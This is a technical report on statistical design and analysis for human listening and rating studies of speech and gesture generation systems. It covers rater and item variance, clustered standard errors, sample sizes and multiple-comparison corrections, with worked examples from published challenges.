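She can use her existing data to plan a better study. The differences between A and B had a variance of 0.25 across sentences. With an error variance of 0.80 and 20 ratings per clip, error accounts for 2 × 0.80/20 = 0.08 of that. The remaining 0.17 is twice the item×system variance, so that variance is about 0.085. She can average each rater's differences over the 40 sentences and estimate the rater×system variance in the same way. Such estimates are rough with 20 raters, so it makes sense to try larger values too.

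With these variances, 80 raters and 200 sentences would give her 80% power to detect a difference of 0.15 points if she collected about 2,100 judgments of each system. Each rater would listen to both systems' versions of about 26 sentences. The total would be 4,200 judgments, only about a fifth more than the 3,520 in her old plan, but from four times as many raters.

### Clustered standard errors

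A good design does not help if the analysis ignores its structure. Suppose that in the earlier study, with 100 raters and 20 sentences, A and B are equally good on average over all the sentences they might have to read. An analyst who treats the judgments as independent calculates a standard error of 0.031 instead of the true 0.109. The analyst will then find a significant difference in more than half of such studies, although the test is meant to find one in only 5%.

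Averaging each rater's scores and running a paired test on the 100 raters gives a false positive rate of about 44% in this example, because the test does not account for how much the result depends on the choice of sentences. Judd and colleagues describe this kind of averaging as typical in psychology and warn that it produces far too many false positives. A paired test on the 20 sentence averages has a false positive rate of about 6%, but only because the sentences happen to be the main source of variation here.

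Clustered standard errors address the problem by measuring how much the result varies between clusters instead of between single judgments. A cluster is a group of judgments that may resemble one another, such as all those from one rater. An analyst can allow for both raters and items by adding the two clustered variances and subtracting the variance for independent judgments, which would otherwise count twice. In the example this gives 0.0018 + 0.0108 − 0.0010 = 0.0116, close to the correct 0.0118. The method becomes unreliable with few clusters, and the example has only 20 sentences. Mixed models, which estimate the separate variances, are the main alternative.

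In *MOS vs. AB*, Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023) repeated 113 of Google's own listening tests to check how much clustering matters in practice. In some tests, listeners rated one system's clips for naturalness, and in others they compared two systems on a seven-point scale. Each test had about 1,000 stimuli with one rating each, and the repeats used the same stimuli.

If the standard error is correct, two runs of a test should differ by 1.13 standard errors on average. The ordinary formula predicted an average gap of 0.024 points between runs of the naturalness tests, but the actual gap was 0.068, 2.8 times as large. For the comparisons, the actual gap was about 1.7 times the prediction. Camp and colleagues then used a cluster bootstrap, which builds thousands of artificial datasets by drawing whole listeners at random, with all their ratings, and records how much the average varies. It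 predicted gaps of 0.069 for the naturalness tests and 0.045 for the comparisons, where the actual gap was 0.050. When they shuffled the ratings among listeners first, the cluster bootstrap gave nearly the same answer as the ordinary formula for the naturalness tests, so the extra uncertainty came from real similarity among each person's ratings.

A standard error 2.8 times too small means a variance about eight times too small, so 1,000 ratings carried as much information as 125 independent ones. For the comparisons, 1,000 ratings were equivalent to about 360 independent ones. This difference makes sense because each naturalness test covered only one system, so a listener's general strictness directly affected the average, whereas in a comparison it mostly cancels. The factor of 2.8 is therefore probably too pessimistic for studies in which the same people rate all the systems. Because the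 repeats reused the same stimuli, they also could not be used to measure the effect of choosing different sentences. That effect is probably small with 1,000 stimuli, but with 20 it could be the largest of all.

Even a clustered interval accounts only for the variation expected from drawing another sample from the same pool of raters. Finkelstein, Camp and Clark (2023) note in *Importance of Human Factors in Text-To-Speech Evaluations* that results also vary with how a test picks its raters and with changes in individual raters' behaviour over time, and that the standard interval for a single test can't include either source of variation.

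Some advice on sample size still assumes that ratings are independent. Yasuda and Toda (2023), in *Analysis of mean opinion scores in subjective evaluation of synthetic speech*, calculated that a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.1 points requires about 1,000 ratings per system. Their estimate is partly pessimistic because it treats every rating as all or nothing, which amounts to a standard deviation of 1.6 points on a five-point scale. With a standard deviation of 1.0, about 385 independent ratings would be enough, but if clustering were as strong as in Google's naturalness tests, about 3,000 would be needed. They also found that in a public collection of ratings for 175 speech systems, with an average of 227 ratings each, the intervals of systems with similar scores overlapped heavily. Allowing for clustering would increase the overlap.

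### How many listeners speech studies use

*Are we using enough listeners?* (Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter, 2015) surveyed the speech synthesis papers at Interspeech 2014, a large annual speech research conference. More than 60% of the preference and MOS studies counted in the survey had 20 or fewer listeners, and about 40% had ten or fewer.

To find out what results such numbers can give, Wester and colleagues reanalysed the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, a contest between speech synthesisers, with some of the listeners left out. The contest had ten synthesisers plus natural speech, which makes 55 pairs. Its 194 listeners were paid participants in soundproof booths, online volunteers and speech experts. For each sample size, Wester and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of listeners, counted how many pairs differed significantly under a strict correction for multiple tests, and compared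 the ranking with the one from all listeners.

With 30 paid participants, the naturalness ranking already correlated above 0.98 with the full ranking, and most of the remaining changes were swaps within two pairs of closely matched systems. Volunteers' ratings were noisier and showed the fewest significant differences in naturalness for a given number of people. This matters for crowdsourcing because volunteers, like crowdworkers, took the test online with unknown equipment. Experts found many differences, but their rankings did not always match the general view.

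Wester and colleagues recommend at least 30 listeners and 150 judgments per system, and considerably more of both for crowdsourced tests. These numbers are best treated as a minimum for systems that differ as widely as those in the 2013 contest. With the variances used above, the smallest difference that 30 listeners and 150 judgments could detect is about 0.35 points, even if every judgment concerned a new sentence. The high correlations also overstate the reliability of small samples, as Wester and colleagues acknowledge, because each subset is part of the full data it is compared with.

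The contest data also show the effect of the other two quantities. Each listener rated each synthesiser's naturalness five times but judged only once how closely it resembled the original speaker. For a given number of listeners, the similarity ratings distinguished far fewer systems. Most of that gap disappeared when Wester and colleagues compared equal numbers of judgments, so it came mainly from having fewer similarity judgments. They also split the paid listeners into groups that had heard different combinations of systems and sentences, and the systems' scores changed substantially from group to group. Groups this small differ partly because of who is in them, but Wester and colleagues take the changes as a reason to have every system read every sentence.

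Sometimes the number of raters limits power more than the number of items. Suppose the rater×system variance were 0.10 and the item×system variance 0.05, the reverse of the values used above. With 2,000 judgments per system, a design with 20 raters and 100 sentences could then detect a difference of 0.30 points, while one with 100 raters and 20 sentences could detect 0.25. A developer who copies another study's ratio of raters to items therefore assumes the same variances as that study.

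### Ratings per item

Ratings per item do not appear in the formula at all. If a study compares average scores, and its number of raters and judgments is fixed, then the best number of ratings per item is one. In the table, 100 raters and 2,000 judgments detect 0.30 points with 100 ratings per item and 0.12 with one. (One rating per item does have a drawback. The developer can no longer tell differences between items from error, which makes it harder to plan the next study.)

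Several recent papers seem to recommend the opposite. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated comparisons between two models with a fixed total number of ratings and found that as many as 100 ratings per item could be better than a few. But their models have a different task, which is to predict how people would rate something, such as how toxic a comment is. The researcher scores the models by how closely they match the human ratings, so the number of ratings per item affects the quality of the answer key.

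In an invented example, individual ratings of a comment vary with a standard deviation of 0.9. Model A predicts the average rating of every comment exactly, and model B is always 0.2 too high. If the answer key has one rating per comment, the average error is 0.72 points for A and 0.74 for B, a gap of 0.02. With 100 ratings per comment, the average errors are 0.07 and 0.20, a gap of 0.13. With a budget of 2,500 ratings, A is ahead by about 4.6 standard errors if 2,500 comments get one rating each, and by about 6.3 if 25 comments get 100 each. The example favours many ratings per item because B makes the same mistake on every comment. If its mistakes varied, 25 comments might not represent them well.

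Homan and colleagues found this pattern for the average error and for a measure that compares the full spread of human and model responses. They say that a third measure, which counts the items on which one model comes closer to the human average than the other, gains more from extra items. A small change in an item's average usually doesn't change which model is closer, so further ratings of that item add little. Their simulations suggest that even with 1,000 items, a comparison of average errors needs at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total.

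In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) reached a lower figure for data in which raters choose a category. For every dataset they tried, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. The limit to "at least one measure" matters because a developer has to choose the measure before seeing which one gives a significant result. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google, Korn and Welty (2026) explain that the choice between more items and more raters depends on the purpose. Adding items helps more when the aim is to see whether a model matches the majority vote, while adding raters per item is better for capturing the range of opinion.

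These simulations drew the ratings of each item separately, as if no rater had judged more than one. Homan and colleagues name this as a limitation, and their group tested its effect in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026). They used 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. One version of the simulation drew a new set of raters for every conversation, and the other kept the same raters throughout. They compared a model that matched the human ratings with a copy with 30% of its responses altered at random.

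Using the same raters for every conversation weakened the evidence. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for each conversation and 0.045 when it kept the same ones. When the simulation altered only 20% of the responses, 25,000 ratings gave a significant difference in accuracy with new raters, but no budget up to 50,000 did with the same raters. For the average error, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100, the largest number tested, so the optimum may be higher.

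A second dataset came from ordinary crowdsourcing, in which the same few people rated all 20 social media comments in a batch. Keeping the batches together raised the budget needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 ratings to 2,500. The researchers tried only a few budgets, so the real increase could be anywhere between twofold and tenfold. Either way, a power calculation that ignores shared raters overestimates the study's power.

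When the same people rate every conversation, collecting more ratings per item also means adding people to the study, so the simulations with shared raters can't separate the two effects. In a crowdsourced study, a developer can choose the two numbers separately, for example by recruiting 400 people but collecting only five ratings of each item. According to the formula, the benefit for a comparison of average scores comes from having more people.

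### These items or new ones

The right split also depends on how broadly the claim should generalize. Suppose a railway wants to choose a voice for 20 fixed announcements. It doesn't matter how the systems would read other sentences, so the item×system term drops out of the formula. With 100 raters and 2,000 judgments per system, this lowers the smallest detectable difference from 0.30 points to 0.12. Any further money should go to raters, not new sentences. Similarly, a company that only wants to know what its own panel of experts thinks can drop the rater×system term.

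Developers who say "B sounds more natural than A" normally mean that this holds for sentences and listeners outside the study. An analysis that treats the items as fixed can be correct for the 20 sentences tested and still give a false impression of the systems.

*Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should draw new stimuli by the same criteria as new participants, and that it often needs more stimuli than the original study had. A repeat with 500 new raters and the same 20 sentences can confirm that people prefer B's readings of those sentences. But if B won the first time because the sentences happened to suit it, it will probably win again for the same reason.

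## How corrections for many comparisons work

So far, this report has considered only one comparison, between systems A and B. Comparing k systems with one another takes k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, because each system is compared with k − 1 others and each pair counts once. Five systems form 10 pairs, eight form 28, and the 15 in the gesture contest form 105. If all 15 were equally good, testing each pair at the 0.05 level would produce about five false positives on average.

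When 15 equally good systems with equally precise averages are compared in pairs at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive among the 105 tests is about 82%. With five systems it is 29%. If the 105 tests were independent, the chance would be 1 − 0.95^105, or 99.5%. It is lower because pairs that share a system are related. If A's score happens to come out too high, A will tend to beat several rivals at once, so false positives come in clusters.

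A correction replaces the 0.05 threshold with stricter ones to limit an error rate over a family of tests. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant. That share counts as zero when no difference is declared significant.

### Four procedures

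Let m be the number of tests in the family and α the error rate the developer will accept, here 0.05. She sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, so the p-value at rank 1 is the strongest evidence of a difference.

**Bonferroni.** With m comparisons, a difference counts as significant if its p-value is at most α/m. Each true null hypothesis then has at most an α/m chance of producing a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive (the FWER) is no greater than the sum of these chances. Since there are at most m true null hypotheses, the FWER is at most α, however the tests are related.

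For m tests, **Holm's method** compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2) and so on, and declares differences significant until a p-value exceeds its threshold. To see why the looser thresholds are safe, suppose m₀ of the null hypotheses are true, and consider the first false positive. Every difference declared before it was real, so at least m₀ tests remained and the threshold was at most α/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ true nulls has a p-value that small is at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α. Holm's method therefore gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni, under any dependence between the tests, and never finds fewer differences.

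**Benjamini-Hochberg (BH).** BH compares the i-th smallest of the m p-values with the threshold iα/m and finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold. That difference and all those with smaller p-values are significant (*Multiple testing*, 2026). If the tests are independent, the FDR is at most α times the share of null hypotheses that are true. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, point out that the FDR equals the FWER when every null hypothesis is true and is smaller otherwise. When no systems differ, any declared difference makes the false share 100%, so BH limits the chance of a false positive as strictly as Holm does. When some differences are real, BH allows more false positives than Holm.

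The **Benjamini-Yekutieli** procedure divides α by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests, and then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure. This controls the false discovery rate (FDR) under any dependence between the tests. The divisor is 2.9 for 10 tests and 5.2 for 105.

### Ten p-values from five systems

The table applies all four procedures to invented p-values for systems A to E.

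| Rank | Pair | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | BH threshold | Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–E | 0.0005 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | B–E | 0.002 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | C–E | 0.004 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | D–E | 0.007 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | A–C | 0.012 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0085 |
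| 6 | B–C | 0.019 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | A–D | 0.028 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.0350 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | A–B | 0.045 | 0.0050 | 0.0167 | 0.0400 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | B–D | 0.21 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 | 0.0450 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | C–D | 0.60 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0171 |
| | **Significant differences** | 8 uncorrected | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |

The BH thresholds follow from a rough count of false positives. If the developer declares every difference with a p-value up to 0.028 significant, she expects at most 10 × 0.028 = 0.28 false positives. That is 4% of the seven differences declared, which is acceptable. If she also declares the next difference, at p = 0.045, she expects at most 0.45 false positives among eight, or 5.6%, which is too high.

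A p-value can exceed its own threshold and still be significant under BH. Suppose the eighth and ninth p-values had been 0.042 and 0.044. The eighth is above its threshold of 0.040, but the ninth is below 0.045, so all nine differences are significant. BH is sometimes described as comparing each p-value only with its own threshold, which would wrongly exclude the eighth.

Many papers report adjusted p-values instead of thresholds. An adjusted p-value is the smallest α at which the procedure would declare a difference significant. For the comparison between A and C, the raw p-value of 0.012 becomes 0.12 under Bonferroni, 0.072 under Holm, 0.024 under BH and 0.070 under Benjamini-Yekutieli, so readers need to know whether a reported p-value is raw or adjusted, and by which procedure.

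Benjamini-Yekutieli finds fewer differences than Holm despite its weaker guarantee. With 10 tests, its threshold is looser than Holm's only at ranks 5 and 6, and only slightly. With 105 tests, it is looser from rank 6 to rank 100. Holm is nearly always the better choice for a study of five systems that needs a guarantee under any dependence.

### The cost in power

Detecting a real difference at a stricter threshold takes more data. For 80% power on one particular pair, the developer replaces the 1.96 in the sample-size formula with the critical value for α/m. With 28 pairs that value is 3.12, and the required sample size roughly doubles ((3.12 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 2.0).

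| Systems | Pairs | Bonferroni threshold | Judgments needed, relative to a single test | Power if the sample stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 80% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.005 | 1.7 | 50% |
| 8 | 28 | 0.0018 | 2.0 | 37% |
| 15 | 105 | 0.00048 | 2.4 | 24% |

The sample size needed for each comparison rises slowly after the first few systems. Going from 28 pairs to 105 increases it by only about a fifth. In a preference test, the number of pairs usually adds more judgments than the correction does. Detecting a 55% preference takes 785 judgments in a single test and about 1,880 at the Bonferroni level for 105 pairs. Testing all 105 pairs would take almost 200,000 judgments with the correction and more than 82,000 without it. Ratings avoid this multiplication because each rating of a system counts in all 14 of its comparisons.

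The power of Holm and BH to detect a difference between one pair of systems depends on the results for the other pairs, so no simple formula gives it. Planning a study with the Bonferroni threshold and analysing it with Holm is safe, because Holm's power is never lower than Bonferroni's. A developer who intends to use BH can estimate power by simulating the whole study with her best guess of each system's quality.

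The power of a correction in a simulation depends on how power is defined. In *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) simulated groups of three, five or ten search systems, modelled on the results of 129 real ones, with each system scored on 10 to 50 search topics. They defined power as the probability that every pair in the group differed significantly. They recommend a Wilcoxon test with BH, which had about the same power as uncorrected tests. Under their definition, BH always has the same power as no correction. It compares the largest p-value with α itself, so when all the p-values are 0.05 or lower, every difference is significant with or without BH.

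Otero and colleagues also measured the share of real differences that each method found among 35 actual search systems. BH again did best of the corrections. But they had classed 590 of the 595 pairs as truly different, and BH is most lenient when nearly everything is significant. It may miss noticeably more real differences when a developer's systems are mostly close together. In an earlier simulation that they cite, Benjamini-Yekutieli came out ahead because it produced the fewest false positives.

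### Pairs that share a system

The guarantee for the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure assumes independent tests, but pairwise tests are dependent. The difference between models A and B and the difference between models A and C both contain the error in A's average. If the three averages are independent and equally precise, the two differences have a correlation of 0.5.

Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, proved that BH still controls the FDR under a kind of dependence called positive regression dependence. Roughly, this means that when one true null has a larger p-value, the other p-values must tend to be larger too. They note that the condition covers comparisons of many treatments with a single control, though for normally distributed scores this applies to one-sided tests.

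Comparisons of all pairs of systems do not meet the condition. If three systems are equally good and A and B get the same score, C differs from both by the same amount, so the p-values for A–C and B–C are either both small or both large. If A and B score somewhat differently, C can be far from one and close to the other. A smaller p-value for A–B can therefore make it more likely that at least one of the other two p-values is large, which is the reverse of what the condition requires.

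In 1999, Williams, Jones and Tukey tested BH on pairwise comparisons in extensive simulations, found that it worked, and called it "the best available choice". They doubted that two real systems are ever exactly equal, so they counted a false discovery whenever the test got the direction of a difference wrong. With BH at level α, the rate of such errors stayed at or below α/2. This is reassuring for a ranking, which depends on the direction of the differences.

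Later proofs apply to particular cases. According to Zhang (2026), Yekutieli showed in 2008 that BH produces a false positive no more often than its nominal level when independent groups with normal scores and equal variances all have the same mean and the thresholds meet certain conditions. In *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests*, Zhang proved the same bound for any three two-sided normal tests at the 0.05 level, whatever their correlations. This includes the three pairs formed by three equally good systems, even if the same raters judged them all. Neither result covers cases where some systems differ and others do not.

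*False Discovery Control for Pairwise Comparisons* (Liu, Leung and Shao, 2017) covers cases where some systems differ and others do not, and it does not require normally distributed scores. Liu, Leung and Shao proved that BH controls the rate of claims that are wrong or in the wrong direction as the number of systems and the number of observations both grow. Their proof requires at least one very large difference. With 15 systems measured equally precisely, this means a difference of about 13 standard errors, which a study might achieve by including a very poor baseline. The proof also assumes that the scores of different systems are independent, but in most crowdsourced studies the same people rate several systems on the same sentences.

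BH can exceed its nominal FDR when two-sided normal tests are correlated, though statisticians long believed it could not. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) gives a counterexample, found by GPT-5.6 Pro, in which the FDR exceeds 0.0104 at a nominal 0.01. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) then showed that the worst case is at least 0.063 at a nominal 0.05. In both constructions, one hidden factor shifts the tests of real and absent differences together. Neither construction is a set of pairwise comparisons, and an FDR of 6.3% instead of 5% would hardly change how anyone reads a ranking.

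*Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (2026) also gives an upper bound on the worst-case false discovery rate of BH. Unlike the divisor in Benjamini-Yekutieli, this bound does not grow with the number of tests. Good simulations and partial proofs support using BH for pairwise comparisons, and the stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli correction seems rarely worth the loss of power.

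A larger worry is that the FDR is an average over many hypothetical studies. With seven declared differences, the false share in any one study can be zero, 14% or 29%, but not 5%. Correlation between tests makes this share vary more from study to study. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, analysed families of thousands of tests with a typical correlation of 0.1. The average false share changed by only about 1% of its usual value, but the standard deviation of the false share between datasets was about 60% of that value. Among 105 pairwise tests, the typical correlation is about 0.25, since most pairs of tests share no system but those that do have a correlation of 0.5. Sun's formulas don't apply directly to so few tests, but a single unlucky set of ratings for one system could still produce several false differences in the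 same study.

### Tukey's range test

Tukey's range test accounts for the dependence between pairs when setting its threshold. If k systems are equally good, the gap between their highest and lowest scores exceeds the threshold in only 5% of studies. Two systems differ significantly if the gap between their scores exceeds this threshold. No pair can have a larger gap than the highest and lowest scores, so the test controls the FWER.

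With 15 systems and large samples, Tukey's test requires two averages to differ by 3.39 standard errors, while Bonferroni requires 3.49. Tukey's test therefore needs about 2.3 times as many judgments as a single test, compared with about 2.4 times for Bonferroni. Holm can detect more differences than Tukey's test because its threshold is looser from about the 35th smallest of the 105 p-values onward.

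According to Liu and colleagues, Tukey introduced the method in 1953, Kramer independently proposed the version for unequal sample sizes in 1956, and Hayter proved in 1984 that Kramer's version keeps the error rate at or below its nominal level. The standard form assumes independent, normally distributed scores with equal variances. Crowdsourced ratings often break these assumptions because the same raters judge several systems and scores vary more for some systems than for others.

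A randomised version does not assume normality. It shuffles each item's scores among the systems many times and records the largest gap between averages after each shuffle. In the search-system simulations, this test had a false positive rate very close to 5% when all the systems were equal. When they all differed, it almost never found every difference among five or ten systems. Otero and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that each difference exceed the largest shuffled gap. The shuffling probably reduces the test's power further, because it spreads real differences among all the systems. One very bad system then widens the shuffled gaps and makes two good ones harder to tell apart.

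### How other systems change the verdict on a pair

With BH, a very bad system has the opposite effect. In the worked example, E is clearly the worst and supplies the four smallest p-values. If the developer drops E and analyses the remaining six pairs with the same ratings, the p-values are 0.012, 0.019, 0.028, 0.045, 0.21 and 0.60, and the BH thresholds become 0.0083, 0.017, 0.025, 0.033, 0.042 and 0.050. None of the six passes, so the three differences that were significant with E in the study (A better than C, A better than D, and B better than C) are no longer significant.

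This happens because BH controls the expected share of false positives among the differences it declares. With E included, declaring every difference with a p-value up to 0.028 gives 0.28 expected false positives among seven differences, or 4%. Without E, there are only six tests, so the expected number falls to 0.17, but only three differences are declared, and the share rises to 5.6%. Including the easy wins over E therefore allows BH to declare more doubtful differences among the others.

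Removing a system can also make a remaining comparison significant. If the developer instead removes D, whose comparisons include the two weakest results, the largest p-value among the six remaining pairs is 0.045. This is below the last BH threshold of 0.050, so all six differences are significant, including the one between A and B, which was not significant before.

Holm's results also depend on which other systems are compared. Without D, all six remaining pairs are also significant under Holm, whereas only three of them were with D included. But under Holm or Bonferroni, removing a system can never make another pair lose significance if the p-values stay the same. Adding an obviously bad baseline therefore can't help a developer get a significant result for her own system under these procedures, but under BH it can make a weak result significant.

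BH is still valid here, because the FDR describes the whole list of declared differences, and a list with many obvious entries can contain a few false ones and still meet its target. But the FDR is misleading when a reader cares only about the few entries at the top of the ranking. A developer can avoid this by fixing the list of systems before collecting data and leaving comparisons with a deliberately degraded anchor out of the BH family, since nobody doubts their outcome.

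### Choosing the family

All of these procedures depend on m, the number of tests to correct for, which statistics alone cannot determine. If the developer compares every pair of her five systems on naturalness, clarity and similarity to a target speaker, in two languages, she runs 60 tests. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.005 if she corrects within each question and language, and 0.0008 if she corrects over all 60 tests. In the gesture contest, Kucherenko and colleagues treated each of their three studies as a separate family of 105 pairs. They used Holm for human-likeness and BH for the two studies of whether gestures suited the conversation, and they did not correct the tests of each condition against chance.

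The claim that the tests will support is a useful guide to which tests belong in one family. If the developer will announce success when A wins on any of three questions, she has three chances to be wrong, and the three tests belong in one family. If she will announce it only when A wins on all three, she needs no correction across them. When A does not actually lead on one of the questions, she can announce success only if that question's test produces a false positive, which happens at most 5% of the time. If she publishes a separate conclusion for each language, for readers who will use only one of them, correcting within each language is defensible, but the chance of an error somewhere in the paper grows with the number of languages.

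Many developers don't need to compare every pair of systems. If A is the new system and they only want to compare it with the other four, the family has four tests, with p-values of 0.0005, 0.012, 0.028 and 0.045. Holm's thresholds are now 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so A is significantly better than E and C. In the family of ten, Holm found A different only from E. BH finds all four differences, because the largest p-value is below 0.05. With 15 systems, comparing one with the other 14 under Bonferroni takes 1.8 times as many judgments per comparison as a single uncorrected test, while comparing all 105 pairs takes 2.4 times as many. Dunnett's test, the counterpart of Tukey's for comparisons with a single baseline, needs slightly fewer judgments than Bonferroni.

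The developer has to choose these comparisons before she sees the results. If she looks at all ten pairs and then reports only the four that involve the system with the best results, she has in effect searched through all ten. A dated plan, published before data collection, is the simplest evidence that she chose the comparisons first.

Cooper and colleagues warn that Bonferroni and similar corrections can limit the power of listening tests. They suggest instead running one overall test that includes all the factors under study, then comparing particular systems. With three systems, the overall test gives enough protection by itself, because if the three are not all equal, at most one pair can be, so only one false positive is possible. With more systems, the follow-up comparisons still need their own correction. If 14 of 15 systems are equally good and one is terrible, the terrible one will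 make the overall test significant, and uncorrected tests of the 91 pairs among the others will then produce between four and five false positives on average.

### Whether to correct at all

Some researchers reject routine correction. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman made the best-known case in 1990, in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons*. He argued that corrections assume nothing is related to anything and chance explains every pattern, which describes nature poorly. He also argued that they reduce false positives only by missing real effects, and that scientists should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong. Critics also find it strange that the evidence for one difference should weaken because a researcher examined others.

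Part of this applies well to generative models, because two systems built in different ways are almost never exactly equal, so the hypothesis that all 15 are the same is implausible. But correction is still useful if the differences are tiny, because about five of 105 uncorrected tests would then be significant, and about half of those would favour the worse system. Rothman's argument also works best when readers see every comparison and can treat each as a lead, and much less well when an abstract mentions only the wins.

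Sander Greenland and James Robins replied in 1991 that adjustment is sometimes useful, but proposed a different kind, based on empirical Bayes. Their method estimates from the data how much the true effects vary, then pulls each estimate towards the average, moving noisy estimates furthest. In a set of speech systems, an extreme score based on few ratings would move a lot, while a well-measured one would hardly move. This addresses the exaggeration that low power causes, which a stricter threshold makes worse. The method depends on the systems being similar enough that ratings of some help estimate the scores of others. A human recording or a broken baseline would distort the estimated spread, so it should be excluded.

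Whether and how to correct often depends on how much harm a false positive would do compared with a missed real difference. A developer screening 20 early versions of a model, who will test the promising ones again with new raters, loses little by following a false lead but may lose a lot by discarding a real improvement. She can reasonably leave the screening uncorrected, as long as the final claim rests on the new data. A company that advertises its system as better than four named competitors gets no second test before the public reads the claim, so the Holm correction suits it better. In either case, publishing the uncorrected p-values and the size of every difference, however small, lets readers who would have chosen another family of comparisons apply their own correction.

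## What correction changed in published evaluations

Few published evaluations report results both before and after correction, so readers usually cannot tell how much the correction changed. The GENEA Challenges, the series that includes the 2023 gesture contest, publish enough numbers for readers to work out much of the change. Every team trains its system on the same recordings, and the organisers pay online raters to judge all the systems together. Kucherenko, Wolfert and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* that one reason for joint contests is that separate studies often can't recruit enough people, which leaves many pairs of systems without a significant difference.

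### The 2020 contest

The first contest compared five entries, two older baseline systems, and recorded human motion. Kucherenko, Jonell and colleagues (2021), in *A Large, Crowdsourced Evaluation of Gesture Generation Systems on Common Data*, report that 125 raters scored how human-like these eight sources of motion looked, from 0 to 100. After a Holm correction, which limits the chance of even one false positive, 24 of the 28 pairs differed significantly. The organisers used a significance level of 0.01, so the smallest p-value had to be at most 0.01/28, or 0.00036. Most pairs still passed because the scores were far apart, with averages between 40 and 59 for the synthetic systems and 68 for human motion. Raters also saw the videos side by side, and every paired test used at least 796 pairs of ratings.

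Another 125 people rated how well the gestures fit the speech, and 29 of 36 pairs differed. This study included a ninth source, human motion recorded during different speech, which averaged 53. No synthetic system scored higher, so raters were apparently rewarding natural movement even when asked about fit. Later contests therefore measured fit with a mismatching test, in which raters compare two videos from the same system, one with motion made for the speech they hear and one with motion made for other speech.

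### The 2023 contest

The 2023 contest had 15 sources of motion: 12 entries labelled SA to SL, two baselines, and human motion. The baseline BM uses only the agent's own speech, while BD also uses the speech and movement of the conversation partner. Kucherenko and colleagues ran three studies.

In the first study, 200 raters scored how human-like the motion looked. In the second, 600 raters compared two videos, one with motion matched to the agent's speech and one with mismatched motion. They answered on a scale from −2 (the mismatched video is clearly better) to 2 (the matched video is clearly better), so a system whose motion ignores the speech should average zero. In the third, 423 raters made a similar comparison to test how well the agent's motion fit the conversation partner. Both videos had the same partner and sound, but the system had generated the agent's motion in response to that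 partner in one video and to someone else in the other.

The organisers found significant differences in human-likeness for 93 of 105 pairs after Holm correction. After Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives, they found significant differences in 56 pairs for fit to speech and 45 for fit to the partner. Their appendix gives the number of raters who chose each answer in the second and third studies, so anyone can repeat those tests with other corrections. The table does this with the test they used, Welch's t-test.

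| Study | Responses per source of motion | Significant pairs, uncorrected | After BH | After Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 938 to 2,000 | about 96 | about 96 | 93 (published) |
| Fit to speech | 1,766 to 1,815 | 58 | 56 (as published) | 41 |
| Fit to partner | 993 to 1,019 | 49 | 42 (published: 45) | 26 |

The approximate figures for human-likeness come from t-tests on the published averages, because the appendix has no raw ratings for that study. By this rougher method, Holm correction would leave 92 pairs significant, close to the published 93. The printed counts offer no obvious explanation for the difference between 42 and 45 in the last row.

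For fit to speech, BH removed only two of the 58 differences that were significant before correction, while Holm would have removed 17. BH removed so few because more than half of the 105 pairs had small p-values, which raised its cutoff to 56/105 × 0.05, or about 0.027.

### Why the three counts are not comparable

The first study used a stricter correction than the other two, so the drop from 93 to 56 to 45 is not a reliable guide to whether the systems differ most in human-likeness and least in how they respond to a partner. With Holm throughout, the counts would be 93, 41 and 26, an even steeper drop after the first study.

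The partner study also collected a little over half as many responses per system as the speech study. If the speech study had produced the same scores from about 1,000 responses per system, its standard errors would have been a third larger and BH would have found about 42 significant pairs, the same number as in the partner study. The smaller sample could therefore account for the entire drop between the two studies.

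The tests also measured different things. Raters in the first study scored each system's motion directly, whereas a score for fit compares two outputs of the same system. The first study used a rank-based test, and the others compared averages. The speech study used 41 segments in which the agent was speaking, and the partner study used 29 in which it was listening. The partner study's task was different even for human motion, because the mismatched recording fit neither the partner nor the agent's own speech.

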